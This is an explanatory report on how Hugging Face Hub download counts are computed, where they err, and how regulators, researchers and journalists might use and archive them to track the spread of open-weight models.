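# Public Download Records as a Tool for Monitoring and Holding to Account AI Model Ecosystems

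## What public download records are and what oversight they could serve

Public download records are figures published by AI model-sharing platforms on how often people and programs download each model. The company Hugging Face runs the largest of these platforms, the Hub, which holds millions of models in public folders called repositories. Most are open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights file can run the model on their own hardware, alter it and share it. Researchers and journalists use download figures to track which models people adopt and who makes them, largely because few other sources cover so much of the field.

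Suppose a laboratory discovers that an open-weight model, four months after its release, writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. A national cybersecurity agency wants to know how widely the model has spread. The agency can see from the download count on the model's Hub page whether it has been downloaded hundreds of times or millions. If somebody has saved that count every week, the agency can also see when the downloads happened and roughly how many came before the discovery. The Hub also links the model to others whose makers have declared that they built on it, each with its own download count. The agency cannot tell from these records who holds a copy or which copies are running.

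### Copies beyond the developer's reach

A company that sells access to a closed model runs it on its own servers, so it can see the requests and switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model gives up both abilities on release. Users download the files and can run them anywhere, even offline, and the files send no usage data back to the developer. If the developer later deletes the repository, new downloads from that address stop, but existing copies still work.

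A recent investigation in the US Congress shows how little a developer may know about who uses its open-weight models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, "but much of that use is hard to track". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb, one of the committees' cases, runs customised versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on a service provider's infrastructure in the United States, and that its AI assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so Alibaba would have no invoice or contract showing the deployment. The committees found out by asking the companies.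 Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, each briefed them on how they had built the models into their systems.

Somebody must have downloaded those Qwen files at some point. If they did so from the Hub, the download added to a public count, probably by no more than the download of a student who tried the model for an evening. Counting such different uses alike is the basic weakness of download records as a measure of use, but it also makes them valuable, because they count a download the same way whether or not the user has any dealings with the developer.

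People also adapt the models they download. The original is called the base model, and the adapted version is its derivative. Some people fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on new examples. Others quantise it, storing each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Others publish an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only together with the base model. Adapters make up seven in ten of the Qwen derivatives in *hf derivatives monthly*, a public tally by organisation. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report of August 2026, reports 151,448 Qwen-based derivatives on the Hub, with about 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day.

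Much of the Hub's traffic goes through repackagers, accounts that specialise in republishing other people's models in compressed or converted form. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), the main study of the Hub's download history, found that three of these accounts (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) together accounted for more than 22 per cent of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers, of which Qwen itself had published 54. The agency with the flawed model would therefore need to look beyond the developer's own account, which in Qwen's case holds very few of the converted copies.

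The host is the one party that serves files from the developer, the fine-tuners and the repackagers, so its record is often the only broad evidence of a model's spread. But that record covers only one platform. Alibaba, for example, also distributes models through its own platform, ModelScope, and a user who copies a model from a colleague's disk leaves no download record on any platform.

### The size of the Hub

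Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users for 2025. By then, the Hub held more than 2 million public models and half a million public datasets, and more than 30 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had verified accounts there. Between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research, the number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million and the number of datasets from 711,000 to a million. That is a net gain of roughly 2,500 models a day, far more than anyone could review by hand. Monitoring is feasible because about 44,000 repositories, or 1.5 per cent of the total, account for 99.2 per cent of downloads.

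People began sharing models on the Hub in 2019, but Hugging Face has recorded downloads only since June 2020, so its records don't cover how the earliest models first spread.

### Request log, published count, release dataset, dashboard

Writers on this subject use "download data" for four different things. They differ in what one entry contains and in who may see it.

| Record | What one entry is | Who can see it |
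|---|---|---|
| Request log | One request for one file | The host; a paying publisher, for its own repositories |
| Published count | One model's total over a set period | Anyone |
| Release dataset | One model's total on one date, with its attributes | Anyone |
| Dashboard | A chart or ranking computed from such totals | Anyone |

The request log comes closest to what the agency needs. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* documentation, it records the time of each request, the repository, the country and the region or city, the software that made the request, technical codes that help distinguish a full download from a check that the file exists, and a scrambled identifier for the user's account, or for the internet address if the user was not logged in. An analyst could use this data to estimate how many separate users in Germany had fetched the flawed model before a given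 day. Hugging Face sells the log as an add-on to its Enterprise Plus subscription, and a publisher can buy it only for the models and datasets it has published itself. The flawed model's developer could therefore get the log for its own repository but not for the repackagers' copies, and the agency could not buy either. The developer could not use the log to warn users by name, because nobody can turn the scrambled identifiers back into accounts.

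The platform computes the published download count from its log, using its own rules. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* page, the server counts requests for certain files in each repository, called query files. Outsiders can see the count and read the rules, but they cannot recount the requests under different rules.

A release dataset gathers many such totals into a table for others to reuse. The best-known accompanies *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study by Longpre and colleagues that covers 851,000 models, 2.2 billion downloads and more than 200 attributes per model, week by week from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of its nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the paper draws on internal data. The public table appears to cover a shorter period. The dataset's description page, which has the same title as the paper, lists the weekly history as running from February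 2025 to the present, and the latest edit to that page is labelled "Correct date range". The public files may therefore not include the first weeks of a model released in 2023.

A dashboard is a web page that draws charts from such data, usually updating them as new totals arrive. Longpre and colleagues note that theirs gives "slightly different results" from the paper, because the dashboard uses public counts and the paper uses internal counts that exclude repeated requests. The difference can be large. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported that Chinese models had 44.2 per cent of downloads of popular new models and American ones 27.9 per cent, and attributed these figures to the study. The paper's figures for models less than a year old are 17.1 and 15.8 per cent. The Decoder's table also credits China with 2.7 billion downloads, more than the paper counts for all countries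 over five years, so the two sets of figures cannot come from the same record. The table most likely came from the dashboard. Both sources put China ahead, but a reader who took the size of the lead from the press report and the method from the paper would be combining two different measurements.

The phrase "public download logs" is common in this literature and nearly always means published aggregates. Longpre and colleagues write that they release the "complete historical download logs" of the Hub, but the data they describe are weekly totals per model. Hugging Face does publish some other data from its request records, including a monthly table of traffic from each coding agent (a program that writes software with little supervision), though only as percentages. When a reader of Interconnects, a newsletter that tracks open models, asked for downloads by region, the reply was that Hugging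 Face does not offer them.

### Three tasks for an overseer

The broadest use of download records is to monitor who supplies the ecosystem. A competition authority would want to know whether a few developers are gaining control over the models everyone else builds on. A security agency would want to know how far domestic companies depend on suppliers in one foreign country. Both need shares by developer and by country over several years, and both can use a flawed count if the flaws stay constant, because they are looking for changes. Researchers already do this work in public. Lambert and Brand (2026), who follow about 1,500 leading open language models, report that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Kaffee and Longpre (2025), in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, argue that download data lets governments observe shifts in influence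 that they could otherwise only guess at.

Download shares would probably be weak evidence in a competition case. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the Longpre study, referred to "market power" in its first version. A later revision refers to "usage share" instead and states outright that downloads do not measure revenue or deployment. That correction seems right. Nobody pays for most of these downloads, and an authority that found one developer with half of them would have a reason to open an inquiry but very little of the evidence needed to finish it.

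Journalists can use the same figures more modestly, to check what companies say about themselves. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared this with Hugging Face's own count for Qwen in 2026, which was 2,045 million, so Alibaba's figure is nearly 50% higher. The company had also claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice the number on the Hub. Downloads from ModelScope and elsewhere may explain the gap, so it does not prove the company wrong, but outsiders can confirm only the part recorded on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's counts do confirm that Alibaba ranks ahead of Google, with 418 million downloads, and Meta, with 227 million.

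Tracing exposure to a bad release is a narrower job, and it falls to a security agency, the host, or the researcher who found the fault. They need a list of every repository that contains the affected weights, the dates when people could download them, and a way to reach the people who did. Completeness matters more here than precision. A ten per cent error in a count would barely change the response, whereas missing one repackager could leave thousands of users without a warning. The House committees, in a group of recommendations headed "Know What Is Running", start with the company, which can check an inventory of its models for the bad one. A download record starts with the model instead, which helps when most companies have no such inventory. But the download history behind *Economies of Open Intelligence* leaves out models that were removed or made private before the data was collected,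 and those are likely to include dangerous releases.

The remaining task, deciding whether a model meets a legal threshold, belongs to an AI regulator such as the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission may consider a model's reach when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. For this, a regulator needs an absolute number that is accurate on a particular date and that it can defend if the developer challenges it. Download counts are least suited to this task. Hugging Face, in its guidance to researchers, calls them useful but imperfect and warns that they are less reliable for absolute comparisons. The published count also covers requests worldwide, while a regulator will usually care about users in its own territory. To count those users, it would need the country and user columns, which exist only in the private log.

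## How a download is counted and what the count misses

A program that loads a model from the Hub sends a separate request for each file it needs. Hugging Face counts only some of these requests toward the model's download total, and its choice of which to count explains many of the oddities in the published figures.

### From request to published number

When a programmer loads a language model with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, the library first requests config.json from the Hub. This small text file describes the model's structure, such as its number of layers. The library then fetches the weights, which for a large model may be split into dozens of files called shards. Hugging Face counts only requests for the query file, in this case config.json, so the load adds one to the count however many shards follow. Counting every file would make a model split into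 forty shards look far more popular than an equally used model stored in one.

The server counts downloads without any extra information from the user's program. A program that fetches only config.json, to check the model's type, adds as much to the count as one that also downloads 200 gigabytes of weights.

A program can send a GET request for a file's contents or a HEAD request for only a description of the file, such as its size and version. Hugging Face counts both as downloads. Its download software keeps a copy of each file in a cache, a folder on the user's disk. Before downloading a file again, the software sends a HEAD request and reads the file's etag, a label for its current version (listed among the file details in Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*). If the saved copy has the same etag, the software uses that copy. A program that loads a saved model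 every morning can therefore raise the count every morning without downloading any weights.

Users often hear that loading a model again from a cache doesn't add to its download count, as in a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*. That is true for a program working offline, but under Hugging Face's stated rule it isn't true for one that checks for updates. Read literally, the rule would count a first load twice, once for the HEAD request and once for the GET request that follows. In its explanation of the rule, Hugging Face doesn't specify whether it merges such pairs.

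### Rules that differ by library

By default, the server counts requests for config.json, config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml as downloads. Some libraries store models differently, so their developers can register a different rule in public code. NeMo, for example, packs models into .nemo archives, and every request for one counts. For adapters, the server may count requests for adapter_config.json. An adapter works only with its base model, so loading one for the first time usually adds a download to both repositories.

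Hugging Face counts each download of a file in GGUF, the format many repackagers use, because each file contains everything needed to run a model. A repackager often offers the same model at several levels of compression, with one file for each. Most people download a single file and add one to the count, but someone who clones (copies) the whole repository adds one for every GGUF file in it.

Hugging Face uses a special filter to count downloads of models for diffusers, its library for image generators. The library first requests a file called model_index.json. Many people instead use programs with a graphical interface, for which they download one large weights file by hand and never request model_index.json. The filter therefore counts requests for model_index.json and for any weights file at the top level of the repository. It ignores weights in subfolders because the library fetches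 those after model_index.json, and including them would count the same download twice.

| Kind of repository | Requests that count | Effect of cloning everything once |
|---|---|---|
| Default | config.json or one of three similar files | Usually one download |
| NeMo | Every .nemo file | One per .nemo file |
| GGUF | Every .gguf file | One per .gguf file |
| Diffusers | model_index.json and top-level .safetensors, .ckpt and .bin files | One, plus one per top-level weights file |

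These rules were in place by October 2024, and the system appears to have stayed the same since, though rules for particular libraries may have changed. In July 2026, *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (Friedman, 2026) described the same system, which counts GET and HEAD requests for designated files that vary by library. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download more loosely, as any request to the address that serves model files, but its figures come from Hugging Face's own counters, so the narrower definition applies to them too.

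Download comparisons are most reliable between models from the same library. Many comparisons are of this kind, since Transformers accounts for 55.4 per cent of downloads in Friedman's sample of the 3,000 most-downloaded models. Comparing a developer's original repository with a GGUF conversion of the same model is less reliable because the two use different libraries.

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads by a different rule. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, the server treats all the files that one internet address requests from a dataset within five minutes as a single download. This keeps a dataset of a thousand files from registering a thousand downloads each time someone fetches it, but it also merges colleagues who share an office connection and download the same dataset at the same time. Before September 2024, Hugging Face instead counted calls to load_dataset, a command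 in its Python library, and left out its own automated tests and anyone who downloaded the files by hand. A chart of dataset downloads that spans that month therefore combines two different measurements.

### Two companies, one model

Two imaginary companies use the same model. The first has not yet released its product, and its test system loads the model 500 times a day for 30 days. The second downloads the model once, copies it to its own servers and uses it to answer questions from a million customers.

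If each load produces one counted request, the first company adds 500 × 30 = 15,000 downloads and the second adds one. If the server counts both a HEAD and a GET request for each load, the two figures double. Hugging Face publishes raw counts like these. In its guide to the figures publishers receive, it says they "are not deduplicated by user", and it directs anyone who wants unique downloaders to the request log it sells.

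Longpre and colleagues had access to internal data and counted at most one download per user per day. Under that rule the test system adds 30 downloads instead of 15,000, and the second company still adds one.

The five-minute rule for datasets would give a count in between. If the test system spread its 500 loads evenly over the day from one address, it would send a request about every three minutes. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so the rule would count at most 288 × 30 = 8,640 downloads in 30 days.

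| Counting rule | Test system, no customers | Live service, a million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Every counted request | 15,000 | 1 |
| One per address per five minutes | Up to 8,640 | 1 |
| One per user per day | 30 | 1 |

Deduplication removes 99.8 per cent of the test system's downloads, but the company with no customers still has 30 times as many counted downloads as the company with a million. Changing the counting rule can't fix this, because those million customers never send a request to the Hub.

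The result also depends on how the host recognises a user. If people are not logged in, the host can tell them apart in the log only by internet address. Many companies run tests on rented machines that exist for only a few minutes. If each of the 500 daily loads came from a new machine with a new address and no account, deduplication by address would remove none of them.

For the Hub as a whole, the two ways of counting give very different totals. Friedman's 3,000 models recorded 2.81 billion raw downloads in 30 days. Longpre and colleagues, who removed repeat requests, counted 2.2 billion over more than five years. The Hub grew between the two measurements, but growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The most-downloaded model in Friedman's sample, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning. It recorded 255.4 million downloads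 in the 30 days, or nearly a hundred every second.

Rankings also depend on the counting method. The only text generator in the top ten of Friedman's raw list is the small Qwen3-0.6B. AI World, which publishes charts of Hub data, points out that much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 rank very high in the deduplicated list by Longpre and colleagues. Deduplication probably explains only part of the difference, because that list also excludes downloads of models more than a year old.

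### Automated requests

Test systems like the one in the example are common. Software teams use continuous integration, which runs automatic tests whenever somebody changes the code, and a program that works with AI models needs a model to test on. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a popular program for running language models, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small model with little real use.

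Test traffic inflates some counts more than others. Lambert and Brand expect it to inflate the counts of small models most, especially the first small model with a new architecture, because developers test with that model in place of all the larger ones built the same way. Hugging Face acknowledged in March 2026 that automated systems inflate the counts of small models, although it maintains that the preference for small models is real.

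Some counted downloads have come from the platform itself. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a user called jodiak asked why a private model that nobody had used showed about 11 downloads. A Hugging Face employee replied that the company's service for trying models in the browser was raising the count, and offered to look into excluding it.

Downloads can be roughly compared with likes, which take more human effort because a user must log in and click a button. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.36 between downloads and likes on the Hub, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. Automated downloads are one possible reason for the weak correlation, but many people also use a model every day without liking it. Analysts filter out some of the automated traffic afterwards, but they can't recover downloads that the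 Hub never recorded.

### Uses that leave no trace

The second company's service shows the largest gap, and cloud providers create similar gaps when they serve customers from their own copies of popular models. Lambert and Brand warn that such copies, together with downloads from other platforms such as ModelScope, lead to undercounts of some model families.

These gaps probably affect serious commercial use more than casual use. A business that depends on a model has good reason to keep its own copy so that its service doesn't fail when the Hub is down. A student or a test script usually requests the model from the Hub each time because that is easier. Nobody can estimate the missing share from the Hub's records alone.

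Downloads from the Hub can also go unrecorded. If a repository has no recognised query file, its page can show zero downloads even while people are downloading its weights. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher reported that downloads through direct links and Hugging Face's Python tools did not change a model's count. After the publisher added a dummy config.yaml unrelated to the model, the Hub counted requests for that file.

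A repository can show zero downloads even when it contains the file used for counting. Two search models from the publisher OpenSearch-AI showed zero for months, although both repositories contained config.json and the publisher's script downloaded it. Hugging Face's support team traced the fault to the label "colpali" on the repositories, and the counts appeared once the publisher removed it. The label had probably placed the models under a rule that counted downloads of a different file.

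Accurate counts therefore depend partly on whether somebody notices the problem and fixes it. Hugging Face's staff sometimes do this themselves. In *Make sure download stats work*, for example, nielsr proposed a new counting rule for another developer's model. The company Software Mansion built a fix into its own software. Its *Function* reference page describes a command, triggerHuggingFaceDownloadCounter, that raises the Hub's counter when an app fetches a file from one of the company's repositories. The command is presumably meant to record real downloads that the Hub would miss, but it also shows how easily a program can add to the count.

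A download count of zero does not prove that nobody has a copy of a model. An agency tracing a flawed model should first check the repository's file list to see whether the Hub counts the files that people download.

### The 30-day and all-time counters

Hugging Face publishes two download totals for each model. The one on the model's page covers the last 30 days, and the other covers all the time since the model appeared. Software can request both through the Hub's API, but the API returns the all-time total only if the request specifies it, as a reply in *I tried querying downloads_all_time for some models using HF API Model Info* explains.

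The 30-day counter is easy to misread as a measure of growth. If d(t) is the number of downloads on day t, the counter shows

C(t) = d(t) + d(t−1) + … + d(t−29).

The counter changes each day by d(t) − d(t−30), the new day's downloads minus those of the day that has just dropped out of the 30-day window. When the test system in the example stops, the counter stands at 15,000, then falls by 500 a day until it reaches zero 30 days later. The decline looks like a gradual loss of interest, although all the activity ended on the first day.

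The small graph beside this number can mislead too. A user complained in *Line graph on model cards "Downloads last month" has a serious but* that the line always plunges at the end. This is probably because the last point covers a day that isn't over. The user had passed over many models, believing that everyone had just abandoned them.

Subtracting consecutive daily values of the all-time counter looks like a safer way to find daily downloads, but it works only if Hugging Face never revises the earlier downloads in the total. If A(t) is the counter's value on day t, that day's downloads should be d(t) = A(t) − A(t−1). Lambert and Brand use this kind of subtraction for their figures from August 2025 onwards.

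### The falling totals of June 2026

In June 2026, a developer who saved the all-time download totals of popular models every day noticed that some totals were falling, and posted three examples in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026).

| Model | 8 June | 9 June | 13 June | Change over five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 19,329,213 | 18,001,904 | −1,703,068 (−8.6%) |
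| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 11,018,594 | 10,782,371 | −401,139 (−3.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 6,288,488 | 5,999,035 | −693,748 (−10.4%) |

All three were recent releases, and nobody had deleted or renamed their repositories. People presumably kept downloading the models during those five days, which would have raised the totals. If so, the counter lost more old downloads than the table shows.

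The falls also differed in timing. More than half of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's five-day fall came on the first day, while Qwen3.5-4B's count fell by between 330,000 and 380,000 every day. A single correction applied to every model on one date would not produce Qwen3.5-4B's steady decline.

Another forum member listed possible causes, including the removal of bot traffic, a change to the query files and a bug, and concluded that outsiders could not tell which was right. A Hugging Face staff member later replied that this was "a known issue" and that the team was working on it, but gave no cause. Hugging Face does not appear to have announced a fix. The June entries in its *Changelog* (2026) list new search filters and service accounts but don't mention download counters, and neither do the latest entries as of November. This is only weak evidence that the fault remains, since the changelog mostly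 covers new features.

An error of 8.6 per cent hardly matters for judging whether a model has had thousands of downloads or millions, but anyone measuring daily growth would have calculated minus 375,759 downloads for Qwen3.5-4B on 9 June. The fall also differed between models, so it changed their relative positions as well as their totals. An analyst who saves each day's value as it appeared can at least detect such a revision later.

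Publishers on Hugging Face's paid team and enterprise plans can export years of daily download counts for their own models. By comparing an export from before a revision with one from after it, a publisher could see which days' counts had changed, while outsiders can see only that the total is smaller.

### Counting at software registries

Registries that distribute ordinary software had all these problems before the Hub existed. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, responded by not displaying download counts. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* gives three reasons. Constantly changing numbers are awkward to show on pages that PyPI caches around the world. The counts are also "highly inaccurate", because caches on users' machines lower them, scripts can inflate them, and mirrors (copies of the whole collection on other servers) can do either.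 And they aren't very useful, since a package can be popular without being good.

PyPI Stats, a website that charts PyPI download counts, explains how mirrors are likely to distort them. The counts miss downloads of popular packages when users get them from a mirror instead of PyPI. For a package that almost nobody uses, the mirror's own copying may make up much of the count. Bulk copying of Hub repositories should distort Hub download counts in the same ways.

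Unlike Hugging Face, which keeps its records of individual downloads private, PyPI publishes them in a database. Each entry gives the time, the package version and the program that requested it, so anyone can recount downloads under a different rule. In an example from the guide, pytest, a tool for testing code, had 26,190,085 downloads in 30 days. Counting only requests from pip, the standard installer, gives 24,334,215, about 7 per cent fewer. The database also has a field that marks traffic from continuous integration. The forum thread *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration* discusses using this field to separate people from automation.

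Sites can report different download counts from the same open data. In *PyPI in the face*, lesteve notes that the statistics site Pepy shows higher figures for PyPI packages than PyPI Stats does. Because the underlying records are open, a reader can trace such a difference to the rules each site applies.

The JavaScript registry npm publishes download counts that its 2014 post *numeric precision matters* describes as "naïve by design". npm counts every successful delivery of a package file, including deliveries to test systems, mirrors and robots. Unlike Hugging Face, it does not count a check that finds the user's saved copy is up to date. Its count therefore misses most repeat use. In 2016, npm estimated that about 66 per cent of installations needed no download because the user's machine already had the files.

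The company had considered filtering out robots and decided against it. Filtering takes constant work and is never fully accurate, and developers of testing tools want to see automated downloads because people use their products through automation. Some models are used this way too. For example, a company may use only scripts to run a small model that sorts documents, and a filter that removed all automated requests would leave that real user out of the count.

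HashiCorp's *How We Count Downloads in the Public Terraform Registry* reports that about 2 per cent of download requests were not showing up properly in the company's counts. The counting program missed requests for "datadog" because the publisher's name was "DataDog", and it lost track of packages that had moved to a new name. HashiCorp rebuilt the system to store one total per package per day and to keep the count intact when a package moves.

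PyPI had a much larger error, a bug that made its totals before 26 July 2018 too low by roughly a factor of ten. The bug affected all downloads in proportion, so the shares from that period are still accurate. Researchers can keep using those shares because the guide gives the date and effect of the bug, whereas Hugging Face's forum reply in June 2026 gave neither the date nor the effect of its error.

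## Choosing a data source and keeping a verifiable archive

Hugging Face's public API returns only a model's current download totals. Anyone who wants to know how many downloads a model had on 1 March needs a copy that somebody saved that day, or needs Hugging Face to look up the figure in its own records. Outsiders can check a saved copy against other people's copies, but they have to take the company's records on trust.

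### Where to get the figures

Hugging Face recommends that researchers start with snapshots compiled by community members and use the API for current data or a custom selection. The program *hub stats* makes such a snapshot. It lists every public model through the API, a thousand at a time, and saves each model's two download totals, creation date, file list, labels and declared base models. One version of the resulting table, *hub-stats / models.parquet*, is 462 megabytes.

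Community projects can stop without notice. According to a catalogue of scientific software, the code for *HFCommunity*, a research database built from the API, has not changed for more than a year. The dataset for *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) is a single snapshot that ends on 11 March 2025. It remains useful because nobody can now take another snapshot for that date.

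The newsletter Interconnects, which also produced *The ATOM Report*, launched a free dashboard in August 2026. According to Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*, it updates daily and shows downloads and derivatives by country and organisation. Interconnects collects data on every model on the Hub but analyses only a core of a few thousand language models, which it lists on the code-sharing site GitHub. The dashboard is much better suited to studying competition between leading developers than to finding copies of a flawed model, because Lambert and Brand exclude image generators and search models from their tracked list and GGUF conversions from their derivative counts.

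The list of tracked models also grows. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* tracked 1,152 models, and the later ATOM Report tracked about 1,500. Adding a model can also add its past downloads, so charts from different months may show different figures for the same date. An analyst who quotes one of these charts should save the version of the list used to make it.

Publishers can get more detail about their own repositories. Hugging Face offers them an export of daily download counts, which goes back to January 2021 in the documentation's sample. The request log, the more expensive add-on, is unprocessed, so publishers have to write software to turn requests into counts. They can then apply the rule of one download per user per day and compare the result with the public total.

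Hugging Face also has a similarly named product, *Download Analytics*, but a company cannot use it to find out whether its staff downloaded a flawed model. It shows an organisation how many bytes each member has downloaded and when they last did so, but not which repositories or files they downloaded. Hugging Face keeps the underlying data for only 90 days.

| Source | Period | Detail | Repeated requests | Who can check it |
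|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub API | Last 30 days and all time, as of now | Every public model | Included | Anyone, on the day |
| Community snapshots | From the first saved copy | Every public model | Included | Anyone with another copy |
| Release dataset | February 2025 onwards | Weekly totals per model, with attributes | Probably included | Anyone with other snapshots |
| Internal data behind the Longpre study | June 2020 to mid-2025 | Weekly totals per model | At most one per user per day | Hugging Face |
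| Interconnects dashboard | Probably November 2023 onwards | Totals by country and organisation | Included, except some spikes before July 2025 | Anyone with snapshots, but only from July 2025 |
| Publisher export | Several years | Daily totals per repository | Included | The publisher |
| Request log | Not documented | Single requests | The publisher decides | The publisher |

### The missing years of the main dataset

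Longpre and colleagues announced in December 2025 that they were releasing "the complete history of weekly model downloads" from June 2020 to August 2025. An early description page for the dataset repeated those dates, but Emily Chen, one of the paper's authors, later changed the period to February 2025 onwards. Nearly five years of the promised history therefore appear to be missing from the public files.

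According to the corrected page by Longpre and colleagues, people can now download two tables. One contains all downloads with the added attributes, and the other only downloads within a year of each model's creation. The data come from weekly snapshots and a second dataset that supplies daily updates. The page still lists 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, but these are the paper's totals, which count each user once a day over five years. A table with different dates and a different counting rule is unlikely to add up to the same number.

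In early June 2026, Chen's Hugging Face profile page showed several updates to the main dataset within three days, so the project was still active. The page also listed a separate copy, last updated on 12 January, that appears to have 130,000 rows. At one row per model per week, a single week would need 851,000 rows, so that copy can only hold a selection of the data.

The paper also gives inconsistent end dates for its data. Longpre and colleagues end the history in August 2025 in the abstract, in July in the list of data sources, and in September in the description of the all-time rankings. They sampled the most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, which, counted from June 2020, run only to about July 2025. Anyone trying to match the published shares would first have to guess the end date.

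### What an outsider can reproduce

The public files start too late to test the paper's account of earlier years, including its finding that Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022. They also cover only half of the year to August 2025, over which the paper compares China with the United States. Outsiders can apply the same methods to later months. The paper also prints its annotators' instructions, so outsiders can check the labels given to 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads.

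Journalists who used the dashboard have so far come closest to an independent test. AI World took its figures from the dashboard, counted downloads up to one year after each model's release, and reported that Chinese models had over 45 per cent in 2025. This is close to the 44.2 per cent in the table that The Decoder published, which makes it more likely that the table came from the dashboard too. The table's other rows also differ widely from the paper's figures.

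| Developer group | Paper, one download per user per day | The Decoder's table |
|---|---|---|
| China | 17.1% | 44.2% |
| United States | 15.8% | 27.9% |
| Unaffiliated users | 33.8% | 13.9% |
| International or online groups | 23.8% | 7.2% |

Individuals and online communities together account for 57.6 per cent of downloads of recent models in the paper, but only 21.1 per cent in The Decoder's table. China leads the United States in both, but the paper's other main finding, that influence has spread from companies to independent developers, looks much weaker in the public counts. Repeated requests may explain this, if automated systems mostly load companies' official models. The two tables may also cover different months, or one may credit conversions to the original developer. Outsiders can't separate these explanations without the deduplicated totals. Hugging Face could publish these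 totals weekly for each model without revealing anything about individual users, which would settle most of the question.

Creation dates cause a smaller problem. The rolling window filter depends on them because it keeps only downloads within a year of a model's creation. Longpre and colleagues note that Hugging Face did not record creation times before 2022. The earliest date in *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* is 2 March 2022, although people had been sharing models since 2019, so that date is probably a placeholder. An analyst who took it literally would treat Google's BERT, a language model from 2018, as new in March 2022 and count its downloads until March 2023.

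### How the ATOM Report joins two histories

Lambert and Brand needed figures from before they began saving their own. Hugging Face gave them historical data from November 2023 to 10 July 2025 for six organisations: Meta, Qwen, Mistral AI, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. In early July 2025 they started a scraper, a program that saves every public model's all-time total each day. Their published series is the sum of the two. If F is the supplied total up to the join, A(s) is the scraper's total at the join and A(t) is its total on a later date, then

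T(t) = F + A(t) − A(s).

Lambert and Brand removed outliers from the supplied history, but the scraper's data have no such filter. Their rule uses the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of daily downloads. Suppose those percentiles are 900 and 1,100 for some model, which gives a range of 200. With a multiplier of 2.5, the rule flags any day above 1,100 + 2.5 × 200 = 1,600 downloads. If a faulty test system requested the model 50,000 times on one day in June 2025, the rule would catch it. The same fault in September 2025 would permanently add 50,000 downloads to the total, because that month's data come from the scraper.

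The join at the end of the supplied history also falls within weeks of late July 2025, when Lambert and Brand say China overtook the United States. They put China's lead at the start of August at 23 million downloads. Qwen and Llama each had more than 320 million by September, so a different treatment of spikes could plausibly move the overtaking date by weeks or months. It is unlikely to account for China's lead of 428 million by March 2026.

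It is hard to tell how much the filter removed. Lambert and Brand report over 3 billion downloads for their tracked models in one passage and 2.04 billion in another, and the filter may explain part of the difference. They say the supplied history is monthly but the filter works on daily figures, so an outsider could not reproduce the filtering even with the monthly numbers.

The supplied history has no figures for organisations outside the original six, such as NVIDIA and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Anyone making a regional chart must either leave them out of the early part or estimate when their downloads happened. NVIDIA had only 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026, so either choice probably has little effect on the American total.

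Anyone joining two sources in this way should collect data from both over the same few months and publish the difference. Lambert and Brand had only a few days of overlap, but they could still reduce the risk by publishing the unfiltered version of the supplied history and marking the join on the chart.

### Keeping an archive

An agency or research group that expects to rely on download figures should save its own copies, which takes modest work and storage. Collecting the figures for all of the nearly 3 million models on the Hub takes about 3,000 requests, and saving a 462-megabyte table each day adds up to roughly 170 gigabytes a year.

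1. **Collect every public model once a day, at the same hour.** Record the time of each response, since a full run isn't instantaneous. If a day fails, the all-time totals on either side still give the downloads for the gap, though not how they divide between the days.

2. **Check that the run finished.** *hub stats* tries each page of results up to five times. If a page after the first still fails, the program stops there and uploads what it has, with nothing in the table to show that the rest is missing. A failure a third of the way through would make two million models seem to vanish overnight. Comparing the number of rows with the previous day's catches this.

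3. **Save the raw responses.** Programs that convert the API's answers into tables can make mistakes, and the originals allow somebody to correct them. *hub stats* saves the originals only when the user turns off uploading.

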